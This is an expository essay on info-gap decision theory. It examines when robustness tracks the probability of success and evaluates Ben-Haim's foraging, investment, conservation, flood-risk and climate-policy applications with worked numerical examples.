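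The general theorem allows any *standardization function* in place of subtraction and division. Such a function converts each option's unknown into a number that has the same distribution for every option. The info-gap sets must then contain the values for which this number lies between −h and h. Ben-Haim's example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, but dividing by a scale factor still standardizes it.

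The proof treats the analyst's estimate and error weight as if they described the true distribution. The ranking can still be correct when they don't. If the true spreads are 8 and 2 instead of 4 and 1, the weights are still in the right proportion, so the ranking holds. It also holds if each estimate is too high by half its error weight, so that the true centres are 8 for A and 6.5 for B.

Other mistakes make the more robust option less likely to succeed. Suppose the analyst has misjudged which option is more reliable, and the true spreads are 1 for A and 3 for B. At a requirement of 4, B still has a robustness of 3 against A's 1.5, because she calculates robustness from her own weights. But A would fail only about once in a billion times, while B would fail about 16% of the time.

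Even correct estimates and weights don't guarantee that robustness tracks the probability of success if the errors have different shapes. Suppose A's reward is either 6 or 14 with equal probability, so its mean is still 10 and its standard deviation is still 4. At a requirement of 6.5, A is more robust than B but succeeds half the time, while B succeeds 69 per cent of the time if its reward is normally distributed.

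When the estimate is the true mean and the weight is the true standard deviation, a weaker conclusion still holds for a distribution of any shape. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, an option with robustness h fails with a probability of at most 1/(1 + h²). At a requirement of 4, that is at most 10 per cent for B and 31 per cent for A. These are only upper bounds, so an option with a higher bound may still fail less often.

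### Outcomes that fail in one direction

The proxy property is easiest to establish when all the options depend on the same unknown number, u, and the analyst uses one info-gap model for all of them. Suppose that each option's reward rises with u, so that each meets the requirement whenever u is at or above some critical value. Of any two options, the one with the lower critical value succeeds whenever the other does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution of u. It is also at least as robust, because the sets in the info-gap model must expand at least as far before they include a value of u at which it fails.

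Ben-Haim illustrates this with a chooser who has two models of the world and must pick a setting x between 0 and 1. Her loss is 10x² if the first model is true and 15(1 − x)² if the second is. She guesses that the first has a probability of 0.3, but with little confidence. On that guess the best setting is about 0.78, with an expected loss of 2.33, compared with 2.42 at 0.7. If she can accept an expected loss of 3, a setting of 0.7 is good enough as long as the true probability of the first model is below about 0.46, while 0.78 is good enough only below about 0.43. The more robust setting, 0.7, therefore meets her requirement whenever 0.78 does, and she can choose it without a view on how her guess might be wrong.

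The proof requires that the options all fail as the uncertain quantity moves in the same direction, and these two settings fail in opposite directions. At a setting of 0.5, her expected loss falls as the first model becomes more probable, so with an acceptable loss of 3.5, this setting is good enough when that probability is at least 0.2. The setting of 0.7 is good enough when the probability is at most about 0.61. The setting of 0.7 is more robust (0.44 against 0.33), but if the true probability is 0.8, only the setting of 0.5 is good enough.

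In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim also states a version of the theorem that drops the condition on direction and covers "any loss function" of a single number. The engineer's mounts are a counterexample. Both depend only on the frequency, and she uses the same info-gap model for each. But the spring mount fails in a narrow band of frequencies and works again beyond it, so it can be less robust than the rubber mount and still more likely to succeed, as it is with the bell curve of standard deviation 5. With a standard deviation of 2, the rubber mount is more likely to succeed, working 99 per cent of the time against the spring mount's 91. Each mount's robustness is the same under both bell curves, so robustness cannot track the probability of success under both.

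Ben-Haim includes the condition in the 2011 paper and explains why the proxy property can fail without it. Robustness does not depend on where an option succeeds beyond its first failure. If each of two options succeeds somewhere that the other fails, the less robust one is more likely to succeed whenever the truth is likely enough to lie where only that option succeeds.

The same reasoning limits any theorem meant to hold for every distribution. Suppose each of two options succeeds at some value of u where the other fails. A distribution that puts all its weight on one of these values ranks the options in the opposite order from a distribution that puts all its weight on the other, while their robustnesses stay the same. A ranking can therefore be right for every distribution only if one option succeeds whenever the other does, and a chooser who can see that needs neither probabilities nor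 robustness to pick between them. For all other pairs, including A and B, a theorem has to assume something about the distribution.

Ben-Haim reports that his doctoral student Lior Davidovitch reached a similar conclusion, that a proxy theorem needs "very strict conditions". Davidovitch's thesis, *Strategic Interactions under Severe Uncertainty*, is listed in Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* under 2009. Ben-Haim accepts the finding and says his own contribution is to find conditions strict enough for a proof but loose enough to cover many real decisions.

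Requirements with both a floor and a ceiling fall outside the conditions. In his 2008 paper on economics, Ben-Haim finds that robustness is usually not a proxy for the probability of success when a central bank wants to keep the output gap within a range. Suppose the range is −2 to 2, and one policy has an estimated gap of 0 with a spread of 2, while another has an estimated gap of 1 with a spread of 1.1. The first policy has a robustness of 1 and the second 0.91. But if the gap is normally distributed, with the spread as its standard deviation, the first policy keeps it in range 68 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent. Robustness depends only on the nearer edge of the range, so it doesn't reflect that the first policy can easily miss on either side while the second hardly ever falls below −2.

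Ben-Haim concludes that policy makers have a reason to prefer one-sided targets. That is good advice for a bank that mainly fears one kind of error, but a bank that fears both would be changing its goal to suit the theorem if it followed the advice.

### Coherence

The most general theorem covers options with different unknowns, info-gap models and distributions. Its central condition is *coherence* between the info-gap model and the true distribution. For rewards that rise with u, let c be an option's critical value and m(h) the lowest u in its info-gap set at horizon h. The difference m(h) − c is the option's margin against failure at that horizon. Two options are coherent if the one with the greater chance of success also has the larger margin at both horizons equal to the two options' robustnesses.

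At a requirement of 4, the critical value is 4 for both A and B, because the unknowns are the rewards themselves. At a horizon of 1.5, A's robustness, the worst-case reward equals the critical value for A and is 1.5 above it for B. At a horizon of 3, B's robustness, the worst-case reward is 6 below the critical value for A and equal to it for B. B therefore has the larger margin at both horizons. The pair is coherent if B is also likelier to succeed, as it is with spreads of 4 for A and 1 for B. With spreads of 1 for A and 3 for B, B is not likelier to succeed, so the pair is not coherent.

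The theorem states that the proxy property holds if and only if the options are coherent. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim 2014), the published version, calls these necessary and sufficient conditions. The proof uses the fact that an option has zero room at its own robustness. As long as the sets keep growing, the more robust option still has room at the horizon where the less robust one has none, and the less robust option has already passed its critical value at the horizon where the more robust one has none. Having more room at both horizons is therefore equivalent to being more robust. Coherence then means that the option more likely to succeed is also the more robust one, which is the proxy property itself, apart from ties. The theorem is correct, but checking coherence is no easier than checking the proxy property directly. The useful results are the special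 cases, in which a simpler condition guarantees coherence.

Ben-Haim describes coherence as a weak overlap of information between the model and the distribution, and gives an algebraic example of a model and distribution that lack it. For a concrete case, suppose that a filter running at speed x leaves a residue that is exponentially distributed with mean 1/x, so faster filters tend to leave less. An analyst who distrusts high speeds lets the residue lie anywhere from 0 to xh. If the residue must not exceed 2, robustness is 2 at speed 1 and 1 at speed 2, but the probability of meeting the limit is 0.86 at speed 1 and 0.98 at speed 2.

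Whether robustness tracks the probability of success also depends on the outcome function. If the harm from a given residue also fell with the square of the speed, speed 2 would be both more robust and more likely to succeed, even though the analyst's model of the residue would be just as wrong.

As Ben-Haim stresses, the condition that everything reduces to a single number is easier to satisfy than it looks. An investor may face hundreds of uncertain payoffs, but if she only cares whether her portfolio reaches some total, she can treat the total as the unknown. The outcome then rises with the unknown by definition. But each portfolio now has its own unknown, with its own info-gap set and distribution. She can no longer rely on the easy case in which all options share one unknown, so the difficulty is now in establishing coherence rather than in the outcome function.

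Ben-Haim works this out for risky assets. Suppose the payoffs are jointly normal, with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each payoff varies and how they vary together. The analyst instead uses an ellipsoid around her estimates ũ, with shape matrix W. For a portfolio q and a required total r, the two rankings depend on

robustness: (qᵀũ − r) / √(qᵀW⁻¹q)

probability of success: (qᵀμ − r) / √(qᵀΣq)

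The two expressions are identical if ũ = μ and W⁻¹ = Σ. Ben-Haim points out that the rankings can stay the same even if the analyst is somewhat wrong about both μ and Σ.

The more robust portfolio can be less likely to succeed, as the example of the investor who expects 110 from dividing 100 between two assets and needs her 100 back shows. Her ellipsoidal model made the 80–20 split slightly more robust than putting everything into the steadier asset. Suppose the true standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.10 per unit, in the proportion she assumed. If the two payoffs are independent, the split has a 98.7 per cent chance of returning her 100, against 97.7 per cent for the steadier asset alone. If their correlation is 0.8, the split's chance falls to about 96 per cent, while the steadier asset's is unchanged. The split is more likely to succeed only if the correlation is below about 0.31, so the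 investor needs to know that the correlation is low, though not its exact value.

Ben-Haim's example from monetary policy is less impressive. A central bank sets an interest rate to keep inflation under a ceiling, without knowing how the public's expectations will respond. He shows that the info-gap model is coherent with normal, Cauchy and gamma distributions of the error. But in each case, robustness and the probability of success both simply favor the higher interest rate. With only a ceiling on inflation to meet, the bank does best on both by setting the highest rate it can, which is obvious without a theorem. Real banks hold back because high rates damage output, and the requirement leaves this out.

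### Knowing that the model fits

Ben-Haim asks how anyone could choose a coherent info-gap model without knowing the distribution. For A and B, much of the answer is that the analyst needs only a rough idea of how their spreads compare. Suppose the estimates are the true centres and the errors have the same shape, whatever it is. At a requirement of 4, B is more likely to succeed if A's true spread is more than twice B's. At 6.5, A is more likely to succeed if its spread is less than seven times B's. The analyst assumed a ratio of four. Her choice is the more likely to succeed at both requirements if the true ratio is anywhere between two and seven, so the proxy property holds even if her assumed ratio is quite inaccurate.

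A manager may know from experience that forecast errors are several times as large for new products as for old ones, without being able to give probabilities for the errors. But the proxy property holds only if this judgement is true. If her experience consists of a long record of forecast errors, she can also use it to estimate the chances of success directly. The theorem is most useful to someone who can compare the sizes of the errors but doesn't know enough to put probabilities on them.

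Errors in the centres are a more serious problem. Suppose B's true centre is 5 instead of 7, and the spreads are still 4 and 1. At a requirement of 4, A then succeeds with probability 0.93 and B with probability 0.84, but the analyst still calculates a higher robustness for B. An analyst who agrees with Sniedovich that her estimates may be wild guesses has no reason to expect the proxy property to hold.

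In his slides *The Paradox of Choice*, Ben-Haim (2015) considers whether someone who prefers the more robust option must hold some belief about probability to justify it. She need not assume that all possibilities are equally likely. No such distribution exists if the possibilities are unbounded, and if one does exist, many others would justify the same preference. She also need not be sure that the true distribution favours the more robust option, because choosing it would be reasonable if that were merely more likely than not. She could weaken the belief again, holding only that this is more likely than not to be more likely than not, and so on. Ben-Haim concludes that no single belief in the series is necessary.

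But a person may be able to do without any particular one of her supports and still need at least one of them. Ben-Haim recognizes this and asks separately whether she can do without all of them. He answers only "plausibly no" to whether she needs one, citing Locke's point that people must act on imperfect knowledge. That point permits her to act, but it gives her no reason to think that the more robust option is more likely to succeed, which the proxy theorems were meant to supply.

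The theorems also assume that a true distribution exists. Where Wald's and Knight's doubts about this are justified, the probability of success has no definite value for robustness to track.

Ben-Haim's other answer is that decision makers do not need to know whether their model is coherent. People, firms or animals that happen to use a coherent model will succeed more often than those that do not, and trial and error can lead them to such models without their knowing it. Such learning requires many similar decisions with quick results. A farmer who plants every year might learn how far to trust a new strain of wheat, but a town that builds one sea wall in a century cannot learn this way.

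## Evolutionary and foraging arguments for robust satisficing

Foraging animals face many similar decisions and soon suffer from their mistakes, so they can learn well by trial and error. Ben-Haim expects robust satisficers "to dominate in competitive evolution" wherever more robust choices are also more likely to succeed, because competition removes agents that fall below the level they need to survive. His main evidence is how long animals feed in one place before moving on.

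### When to leave a patch

A bird on a berry bush finds food more slowly as it strips the bush. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when it should leave to get the most food per minute, counting the time spent flying between bushes. Under his marginal value theorem, as Dunning (1988) states it in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to the average for the habitat.

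Suppose that a bird finds 100t/(t + 10) berries in t minutes at a bush and that the next bush is 10 minutes away. Its average intake is highest if it stays 10 minutes. It then eats 50 berries every 20 minutes, including travel, or 2.5 a minute, and its intake at the moment it leaves is also 2.5 a minute. If the next bush were 40 minutes away, it should stay 20 minutes.

In a survey of 26 studies, Nonacs's *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001) found that many animals lengthen their visits when journeys are longer, but also tend to stay longer than the theorem predicts. Nonacs suggested that the predictions are biased because the theorem makes simplifying assumptions, including that an animal cares only about its net rate of energy intake. The theorem also doesn't explain how an animal could find the best time to leave, which Eliassen (2009) notes is missing from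 the classic foraging models.

### A forager with a need to meet

Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, proposed that animals stay longer because they are robust satisficers. In their model, an animal with t minutes left to feed can stay where it is and gain energy at a rate g₀, or pay an energy cost c to move and then gain at a rate g₁. It estimates g₀ from its current intake and g₁ from past experience, both its own and its species'. Either estimate may be wrong by a fraction h, whose size it doesn't know. It needs at least G to survive. The robustness of each choice is

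staying: 1 − G/(g₀t)

moving: 1 − (G + c)/(g₁t)

Suppose the animal has 100 minutes left, estimates that it would gain 10 units of energy a minute if it stays and 12 if it moves, and would spend 100 units on the journey. Staying should yield 1,000 units and moving 1,100, so an energy maximizer moves. If the animal needs only 300 units, staying has a robustness of 0.70 and moving 0.67, so a robust satisficer stays. If it needs 800, staying has a robustness of 0.20 and moving 0.25, so it moves. The two options are equally robust when the animal needs 500.

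Carmel and Ben-Haim compare the two choices at a single moment. Setting the two robustnesses equal turns the comparison into a rule for when to leave a patch whose yield is falling:

maximizer: leave when g₀ falls below g₁ − c/t

robust satisficer: leave when g₀ falls below g₁ × G/(G + c)

In the example, the maximizer leaves when the yield falls below 11, and a robust satisficer that needs 300 leaves when it falls below 9. The more the satisficer needs, the sooner it leaves. If it needs 1,100, the most it can expect from moving, it leaves at 11, as the maximizer does. If it needed only 10, it would stay until the yield fell to about 1.1, even though it could be getting 12 elsewhere.

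The delay comes entirely from the cost of travel, and the two rules would be the same if c were zero. The model treats the cost as certain and the gains as uncertain, so when the gains are lower than estimated, the journey uses up a larger share of them. The model gives the estimates for both patches the same fractional error, so the delay doesn't depend on the animal knowing its present patch better. Carmel and Ben-Haim mention that the error could be smaller for the present patch. If the error weight for the new patch were twice as large, the animal in the example should stay unless it needed more than about 930.

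### The survey

The robust satisficer and the maximizer behave differently only if the present patch yields less than the average elsewhere, plenty of time remains, and the animal's need is low. Carmel and Ben-Haim looked for published tests of the marginal value theorem that compared predicted with actual visits, and found 26, of which Nonacs had already covered 24. The animals included pigeons, starlings, guinea pigs, sunfish, bats and parasitic wasps. They sorted the studies by the average length of a visit:

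| Average visit compared with the theorem's prediction | Studies | Counted in favour of |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 19 | Robust satisficing |
| About the same | 4 | Marginal value theorem |
| Shorter, or too short in rich patches and too long in poor ones | 3 | Neither |

They could not measure how much energy the animals needed. They inferred that the need was low because some animals had unlimited food outside the trials, researchers kept others at 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight, and none died. But a pigeon kept at 80 per cent of its weight may be quite hungry.

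Some of the classifications are also debatable. In Cowie's 1977 study, great tits stayed longer than predicted in seven experiments and about as long as predicted in five, and Carmel and Ben-Haim counted the study as support for robust satisficing. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (2025) counts it as support for the theorem, because the tits stayed longer when journeys were longer. Both readings are reasonable, since the first concerns how long the tits stayed and the second how their stays changed with travel time. But the robust satisficer also stays longer when travel takes longer, so that change doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

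Four of the 19 studies measured how long birds stayed in empty patches. In Carmel and Ben-Haim's model, a bird that estimates the yield at zero has no robustness if it stays, so it should leave. A bird may not yet know that its patch is empty, but the model does not include learning.

More seriously, the model predicts that visits will be too long, but not by how much. The excess ranged from 4 to 157 per cent in one study of sunfish, and some fruit flies stayed up to 25 times longer than predicted. Since nobody measured the animals' needs, some value of G would fit almost any excess. The 19 studies are evidence against the theorem's exact predictions, but they also support every other theory that predicts long visits. In his 2020 lecture notes, Ben-Haim reports that a preliminary survey of 34 studies also suggests support for robust satisficing, but he gives no counts.

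### Other reasons for staying

*Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) again found that rats stayed too long in patches, and suggested that several causes probably combine. Travel may expose an animal to predators or use more energy than the experimenter allowed for. The animal may also be learning about its surroundings while it seems to waste time. In one of the studies that Carmel and Ben-Haim counted, parasitic wasps spent less time on poor patches as they gained experience, which fits learning better than a fixed need.

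Inaccurate timing could also produce long visits. In the berry example, a bird that stays 15 minutes instead of 10 loses 4 per cent of its intake, while one that leaves after 5 loses 11 per cent, so a bird that can't time its departure exactly does better to err on the late side. The experiments in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) suggest that chance plays a part in when people and rats leave.

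The explanation closest to Ben-Haim's comes from risk-sensitive foraging theory, in which an animal maximizes its chance of getting enough to survive. If A and B were feeding sites whose yields followed the bell curves assumed earlier, this theory and robust satisficing would lead to the same choice whenever the animal needed less than 10.

The two theories make different predictions when the need exceeds both estimates. Neither site has any robustness for an animal that needs 11, but a risk-sensitive animal should still choose A, which has the better chance of meeting that need. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this prediction by offering yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds that were getting enough food preferred the fixed number, and birds that were not preferred the variable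 one. Later experiments have often failed to find this switch. Robustness can't explain it where it does occur, although the hungry birds' choice would fit opportuneness if they had given up on guaranteeing enough food.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test of Carmel and Ben-Haim's model would be to change how much an animal needs without changing the patches. Their model implies that hungrier animals should leave earlier, closer to the time the theorem predicts but never before it, while a pure rate maximizer should not change its behaviour. The test would have to take place somewhere safe, because hungry animals may also accept more danger while travelling. If learning explains the long visits, they should shorten with practice, and if travel costs explain them, measuring those costs better should remove the excess.

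Later experiments give robust satisficing mixed support. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023), rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. The early departures count against both the marginal value theorem and Carmel and Ben-Haim's model. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) reports that gerbils did not stay too long but people did, even though the experimenters had told them that searching exhaustively would hurt their results.

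In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the best visit length was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and rats on average stayed longer than that in every condition. Their first visits were close to the best length or below it, but later ones grew to nearly twice the best length in some conditions. A robust satisficer would behave somewhat like this if it subtracted what it had already eaten from its need, since G would then fall during the session. A rat that was getting full or tired might do the same.

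Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010) compared robust satisficing with maximin using data from people making rapid choices between two alternatives, where answering faster brings more chances to earn but more errors. Only about 30 per cent of people struck the balance that earned the most. Maximin applied to uncertainty about the pause between trials fitted the other 70 per cent well, and better than robust satisficing did.

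### From survival to selection

Even if animals do satisfice robustly, it would not follow that evolution favours doing so. Carmel and Ben-Haim argue that an animal needs enough energy to survive and that a more reliable supply of enough energy is preferable, so the most reliable strategy is best. But a more robust strategy is guaranteed to be more reliable only where a proxy theorem holds. One holds in their model if the fractional errors for the two patches have the same distribution. In a simpler model from 2011, Ben-Haim treats the present patch's yield as certain, and the proxy property holds because only the other patch's yield is unknown. But if the present patch yields enough to live on, the animal is sure to survive by staying, which is obvious without a theorem. Ben-Haim warns that real foraging is much more complicated and that his paper "does not deal with evolutionary processes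 per se".

The argument from survival also leaves out reproduction. Suppose the forager that needs 300, and expects 1,000 from staying and 1,100 from moving, faces this choice every day. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the estimate, it has a 99.0 per cent chance of surviving the day by staying and a 98.7 per cent chance by moving. If starvation is the only danger, it lives about 102 days on average by staying and 76 by moving. The energy it collects beyond its needs is about 700 a day if it stays and 800 if it moves, which adds up over its life to about 71,000 by staying and 61,000 by moving. If the number of its offspring depends on this surplus, selection favours the robust satisficer.

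Now suppose that predators also kill 5 per cent of these animals each day, wherever they feed. Lifetimes fall to about 17 and 16 days. Moving brings in about 12,800 over a lifetime and staying about 11,800, so selection favours the maximizer. This is awkward for Carmel and Ben-Haim, because their model differs from the theorem only when the need is low, and animals with low needs are the least likely to starve.

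Over many generations, natural selection favours the lineage with the highest compound growth, even if another lineage has higher average yearly growth or meets a threshold more reliably. Suppose one lineage grows by 10 per cent every year, while another triples in good years and halves in bad ones, which are equally common. If the requirement is never to shrink, only the first lineage meets it. But after five good years and five bad ones, the first has multiplied by 2.6 and the second by 7.6. Reliability still matters, because a lineage that grew by a steady 40 per cent would have multiplied by 29, despite the erratic lineage's higher average growth of 75 per cent a year.

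Ben-Haim also appeals to Darwin's observation that introduced species sometimes displace successful native ones, so the natives can't have been the best possible, only better than their local rivals. He treats beating the competition as a form of satisficing. But strong competition can also push robust satisficers towards the choices an outcome optimizer would make, because the requirement rises as competitors improve. An animal that could once live on 4 may need 9 when its rivals get better at finding food, and at 9 a robust satisficer also chooses A.

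### Shares and foreign markets

Ben-Haim makes a parallel argument about investors. American shares have returned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. In 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found that a standard model of investors who maximize expected utility could not explain so large a gap without implausible assumptions. In the version that Ben-Haim (2005), in *The Equity Premium*, uses, the investors' coefficient of risk aversion would have to be about 40, far above the usual estimates. He supposes instead that investors require a certain level of lifetime utility and maximize its robustness to errors in their estimates of what shares will pay. If each unit invested in shares should return 1.07 and each unit in bonds returns 1.01, then

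1.07 − 1.01 = robustness × 1.07

which gives a robustness of about 0.056. With that much robustness, a risk aversion of about 0.8 is enough, which is an ordinary value.

The model fits these figures, but it would fit any premium, because Ben-Haim calculates the robustness from the premium. The result is also odd for investors who want safety, because annual returns on shares typically vary by about 15 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, they fall more than 6 points below the estimate in about one year in three. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the robustness is low, and takes this to mean that investors give up only a little of the utility they could hope for.

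In 2003, Ben-Haim and Karsten Jeske used the same rule to explain home bias, investors' tendency to hold far more of their own country's shares than standard theory recommends for spreading risk. If investors know less about foreign companies, foreign shares resemble A and domestic ones B, so an investor who needs only a modest return should prefer domestic shares. Ambiguity aversion predicts the same preference. As with Ellsberg's urns, comparing people with different needs could distinguish the two explanations, since only Ben-Haim's account predicts that investors who need a high return should hold more foreign shares.

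## The applied record in conservation, flood risk and engineering

Foragers and investors may act like robust satisficers without having heard of info-gap theory, but ecologists, hydrologists and engineers have used it deliberately. Their work shows where analysts get their estimates and requirements, and how often their advice differs from that of colleagues who use another method, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the advice was good.

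### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived, in places as far apart as Burma and Java. In 1987 Lynn Maguire and colleagues compared ways to save them and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. When conservationists tried it, numbers did not increase, and catching wild animals seriously harmed at least some populations. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues reworked a simplified version of the problem in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (2005).

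They compared three options: moving animals to a safer place, creating a new reserve, and captive breeding. They measured each option by the chance that the population would persist for 30 years. They assumed that only one of four threats was causing the decline, although they thought that all four were probably at work. One of these, demographic accidents, covers chance events that can finish off a tiny population, such as a run of male births. They chose the numbers themselves, partly from their reading of the literature, and stressed that these were illustrations:

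| Cause of decline | Probability | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected chance of persisting | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

A manager who optimizes the expected outcome would choose captive breeding. For the info-gap analysis, Regan and colleagues let every number in the table be wrong by up to a fraction h, while keeping the sum of the four probabilities at 1. They report that the new reserve becomes the better option above a robustness of about 0.15. On their figures, a manager who requires an expected chance of 0.12 should choose captive breeding, though with little margin for error. A manager who can accept 0.07 should create the reserve, which then has a robustness of about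 0.34.

These results do not follow from the table. In the worst case at horizon h, every chance of persistence falls by the fraction h. The other three causes also lose a fraction h of their probability to demographic accidents, under which all three options do worst. The expected chances are then

captive breeding: (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)

new reserve: (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)

and the two are equal when h is about 0.41:

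| Horizon | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.195 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.142 |
| 0.41 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The robustness curves cross, as the paper claims, but at a required survival probability of about 0.071. If the manager requires 0.12, captive breeding has a robustness of 0.22 and the reserve 0.11. If she requires 0.07, the figures are 0.411 and 0.413. Robust satisficing therefore gives a different choice from outcome optimization only if she requires no more than about a 7 per cent chance that the rhinos survive for 30 years.

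The ranking is also sensitive to the estimates. Suppose another expert gives poaching and disease a probability of 0.05 each instead of 0.1, and adds the difference to demographic accidents. The expected chance is then 0.131 for captive breeding and 0.1315 for the reserve, so the two options are almost level even with no allowance for error. Moving a total of 0.1 between the probabilities, which Regan and colleagues assigned by judgement, therefore affects the ranking about as much as a horizon of 0.41.

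The failure of captive breeding is weak evidence for the method. Regan and colleagues knew about it before they began, and nobody knows how the rhinos would have fared in a new reserve. They list five possible reasons for the failure. The analysts may have left out a relevant threat, treated overlapping threats as separate, ignored changes over time, used wrong numbers, or been unlucky. Their info-gap analysis deals only with wrong numbers. The harm done by catching the animals looks more like an omitted threat, since the table has no row for it. Captive breeding did later produce calves, first at Cincinnati Zoo in 2001 and then at a sanctuary in Sumatra from 2012.

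### Reserve networks

Conservation planners often use models that predict where species live when choosing which sites to protect. They usually select the set of sites with the highest predicted value. In 2006 Atte Moilanen, Mark Burgman and colleagues proposed choosing a set whose value would hold up even if the predictions were substantially wrong. They recommended info-gap analysis as "a standard practice in computational reserve planning" (quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*) because nearly all the data sets that planners use are probably uncertain.

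That is a good reason to allow for errors, but the choice of sites then depends on how the planner weights them. Suppose a model predicts 10 populations of a rare parrot in an unsurveyed forest, and a well-studied valley has an estimated 7. A planner who needs 4 populations, and gives the forest an error weight of 4 and the valley a weight of 1, protects the valley. Planners who repeatedly choose this way will tend to buy land that biologists already know, and pass over places like the forest partly because nobody has surveyed them. A season's fieldwork in the forest could reduce its error weight and reverse the choice, so the planner should consider paying for a survey before she buys.

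In 2008, Burgman defended a more modest use of the method. He argued that eventually somebody has to buy the reserve or build the fence, and people then want to know how wrong the model behind that decision can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich replied that he knew of no ecological publication that used info-gap theory to examine a decision already made, and that the ones he knew used it to find the best option.

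The rhino study supports Sniedovich's description because it ranks three options. So does a 2007 study in which Michael McCarthy and David Lindenmayer compared ways to manage land for both timber and a city's water. They were unsure about the risk of fire and how much water pine trees would use. They chose info-gap theory because nobody could produce reliable probabilities in the time available, and they described the best decision as the most robust one. Burgman's use would be easier to defend because someone checking a single plan doesn't have to compare horizons between options, though they still have to judge whether the plan is robust enough.

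### Floods on the Trent

Engineers often design flood defences for the flow that a river should exceed once in a hundred years on average. Few rivers have records that long, so hydrologists fit a probability distribution to the largest flow in each year and extrapolate. They often pool records from similar rivers, a method called regional frequency analysis. For rivers with no gauge, they have to rely entirely on records from neighbouring rivers.

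Hine and Hall (2010), in *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis*, combined regional frequency analysis with info-gap theory for sites in England's Trent catchment. They used a probability distribution for the natural variation in floods from year to year, and an info-gap model for their uncertainty about which distribution is right. They reasoned that similar rivers should have similar L-moments, which are statistics that summarize the average, spread and skew of a distribution. They also allowed for errors in the hydraulic model that predicts where the water will go, first in a simple uniform channel and then in a more realistic two-dimensional model. Finally, they included both kinds of uncertainty in an example flood management decision.

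A simplified example shows how the combination works. Suppose that the largest flow each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for floods. An engineer estimates its location at 200 cubic metres a second and its scale at 50. The hundred-year flow is then

200 + 4.6 × 50 = 430

The designer requires a wall that the river will overtop in no more than one year in a hundred. A wall that holds exactly 430 meets this requirement on her estimate but has no robustness. If both parameters could be too low by the same fraction, a wall that holds 500 has a robustness of 500/430 − 1, or about 0.16. For a river without a gauge, she might double the error weight, which would halve the wall's robustness to about 0.08.

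In this example a higher wall is always more robust, so she cannot choose a height from robustness alone. She can use it to see how much tolerance she gets for the money, but she has to decide how much is enough. The error weight matters most if she has one budget for several rivers, because it then determines where the next metre of wall adds the most robustness.

Hall and his co-authors also stated a premise that Ben-Haim's books leave out. Hine and Hall assumed that the true value would "to some extent be clustered around some central estimate". Hall and Hamish Harvey had gone further in 2009, assuming that values become increasingly unlikely as they diverge from the estimate. Sniedovich quotes both passages in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 15* (2010), and calls the addition a major indictment of the theory. He also quotes a 2009 report for England's Environment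 Agency in which Mervyn Bramley and colleagues found it paradoxical to rely on such an assumption when uncertainty is severe.

An analyst who makes this assumption can no longer claim to avoid judgements of likelihood, but the assumption suits the Trent well. A hydrologist who can compare dozens of similar rivers has evidence that the true distribution is near the pooled one, though she may still doubt that she can assign a probability to each departure from it.

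### Two methods on one climate problem

Developers of rival methods rarely take part in comparing them with info-gap theory, but *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) is an exception. It compares info-gap theory with Robust Decision Making, the RAND method that runs a model over many possible futures, in choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. The paper treats a possible climate threshold and several other key quantities as uncertain, and allows for policy makers learning about the threshold over time. The draft that Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29* (2011) compared four strategies across 2,662 combinations of the uncertain quantities.

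According to the draft's abstract, the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The methods differ in the order of their steps, in how they treat losses and gains, and in how they handle imprecise information about probabilities. Info-gap analysis, for example, starts from an estimate, while Robust Decision Making usually starts from a proposed policy.

Agreement between the two offers limited reassurance, because both analysts used the same climate model and the same short list of strategies. If the model underestimates the damage beyond a threshold, both will be misled in the same way. Given that model, the choice of method mattered only a little. The comparison cannot show whether either recommendation would turn out well, which nobody will know for decades.

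Sniedovich raised a different objection. He pointed out that a computer can check all 2,662 combinations for each strategy, which takes 10,648 results in all, and he saw no reason to examine only the neighbourhood of an estimate. He also asked for the function that generates the rewards so that he could check the results, and learned that it was a separate computer program described elsewhere. His first point is a good one for a problem of this size, because an analyst who has all the results loses nothing by looking at them and can still report how near to her estimate the first failure lies.

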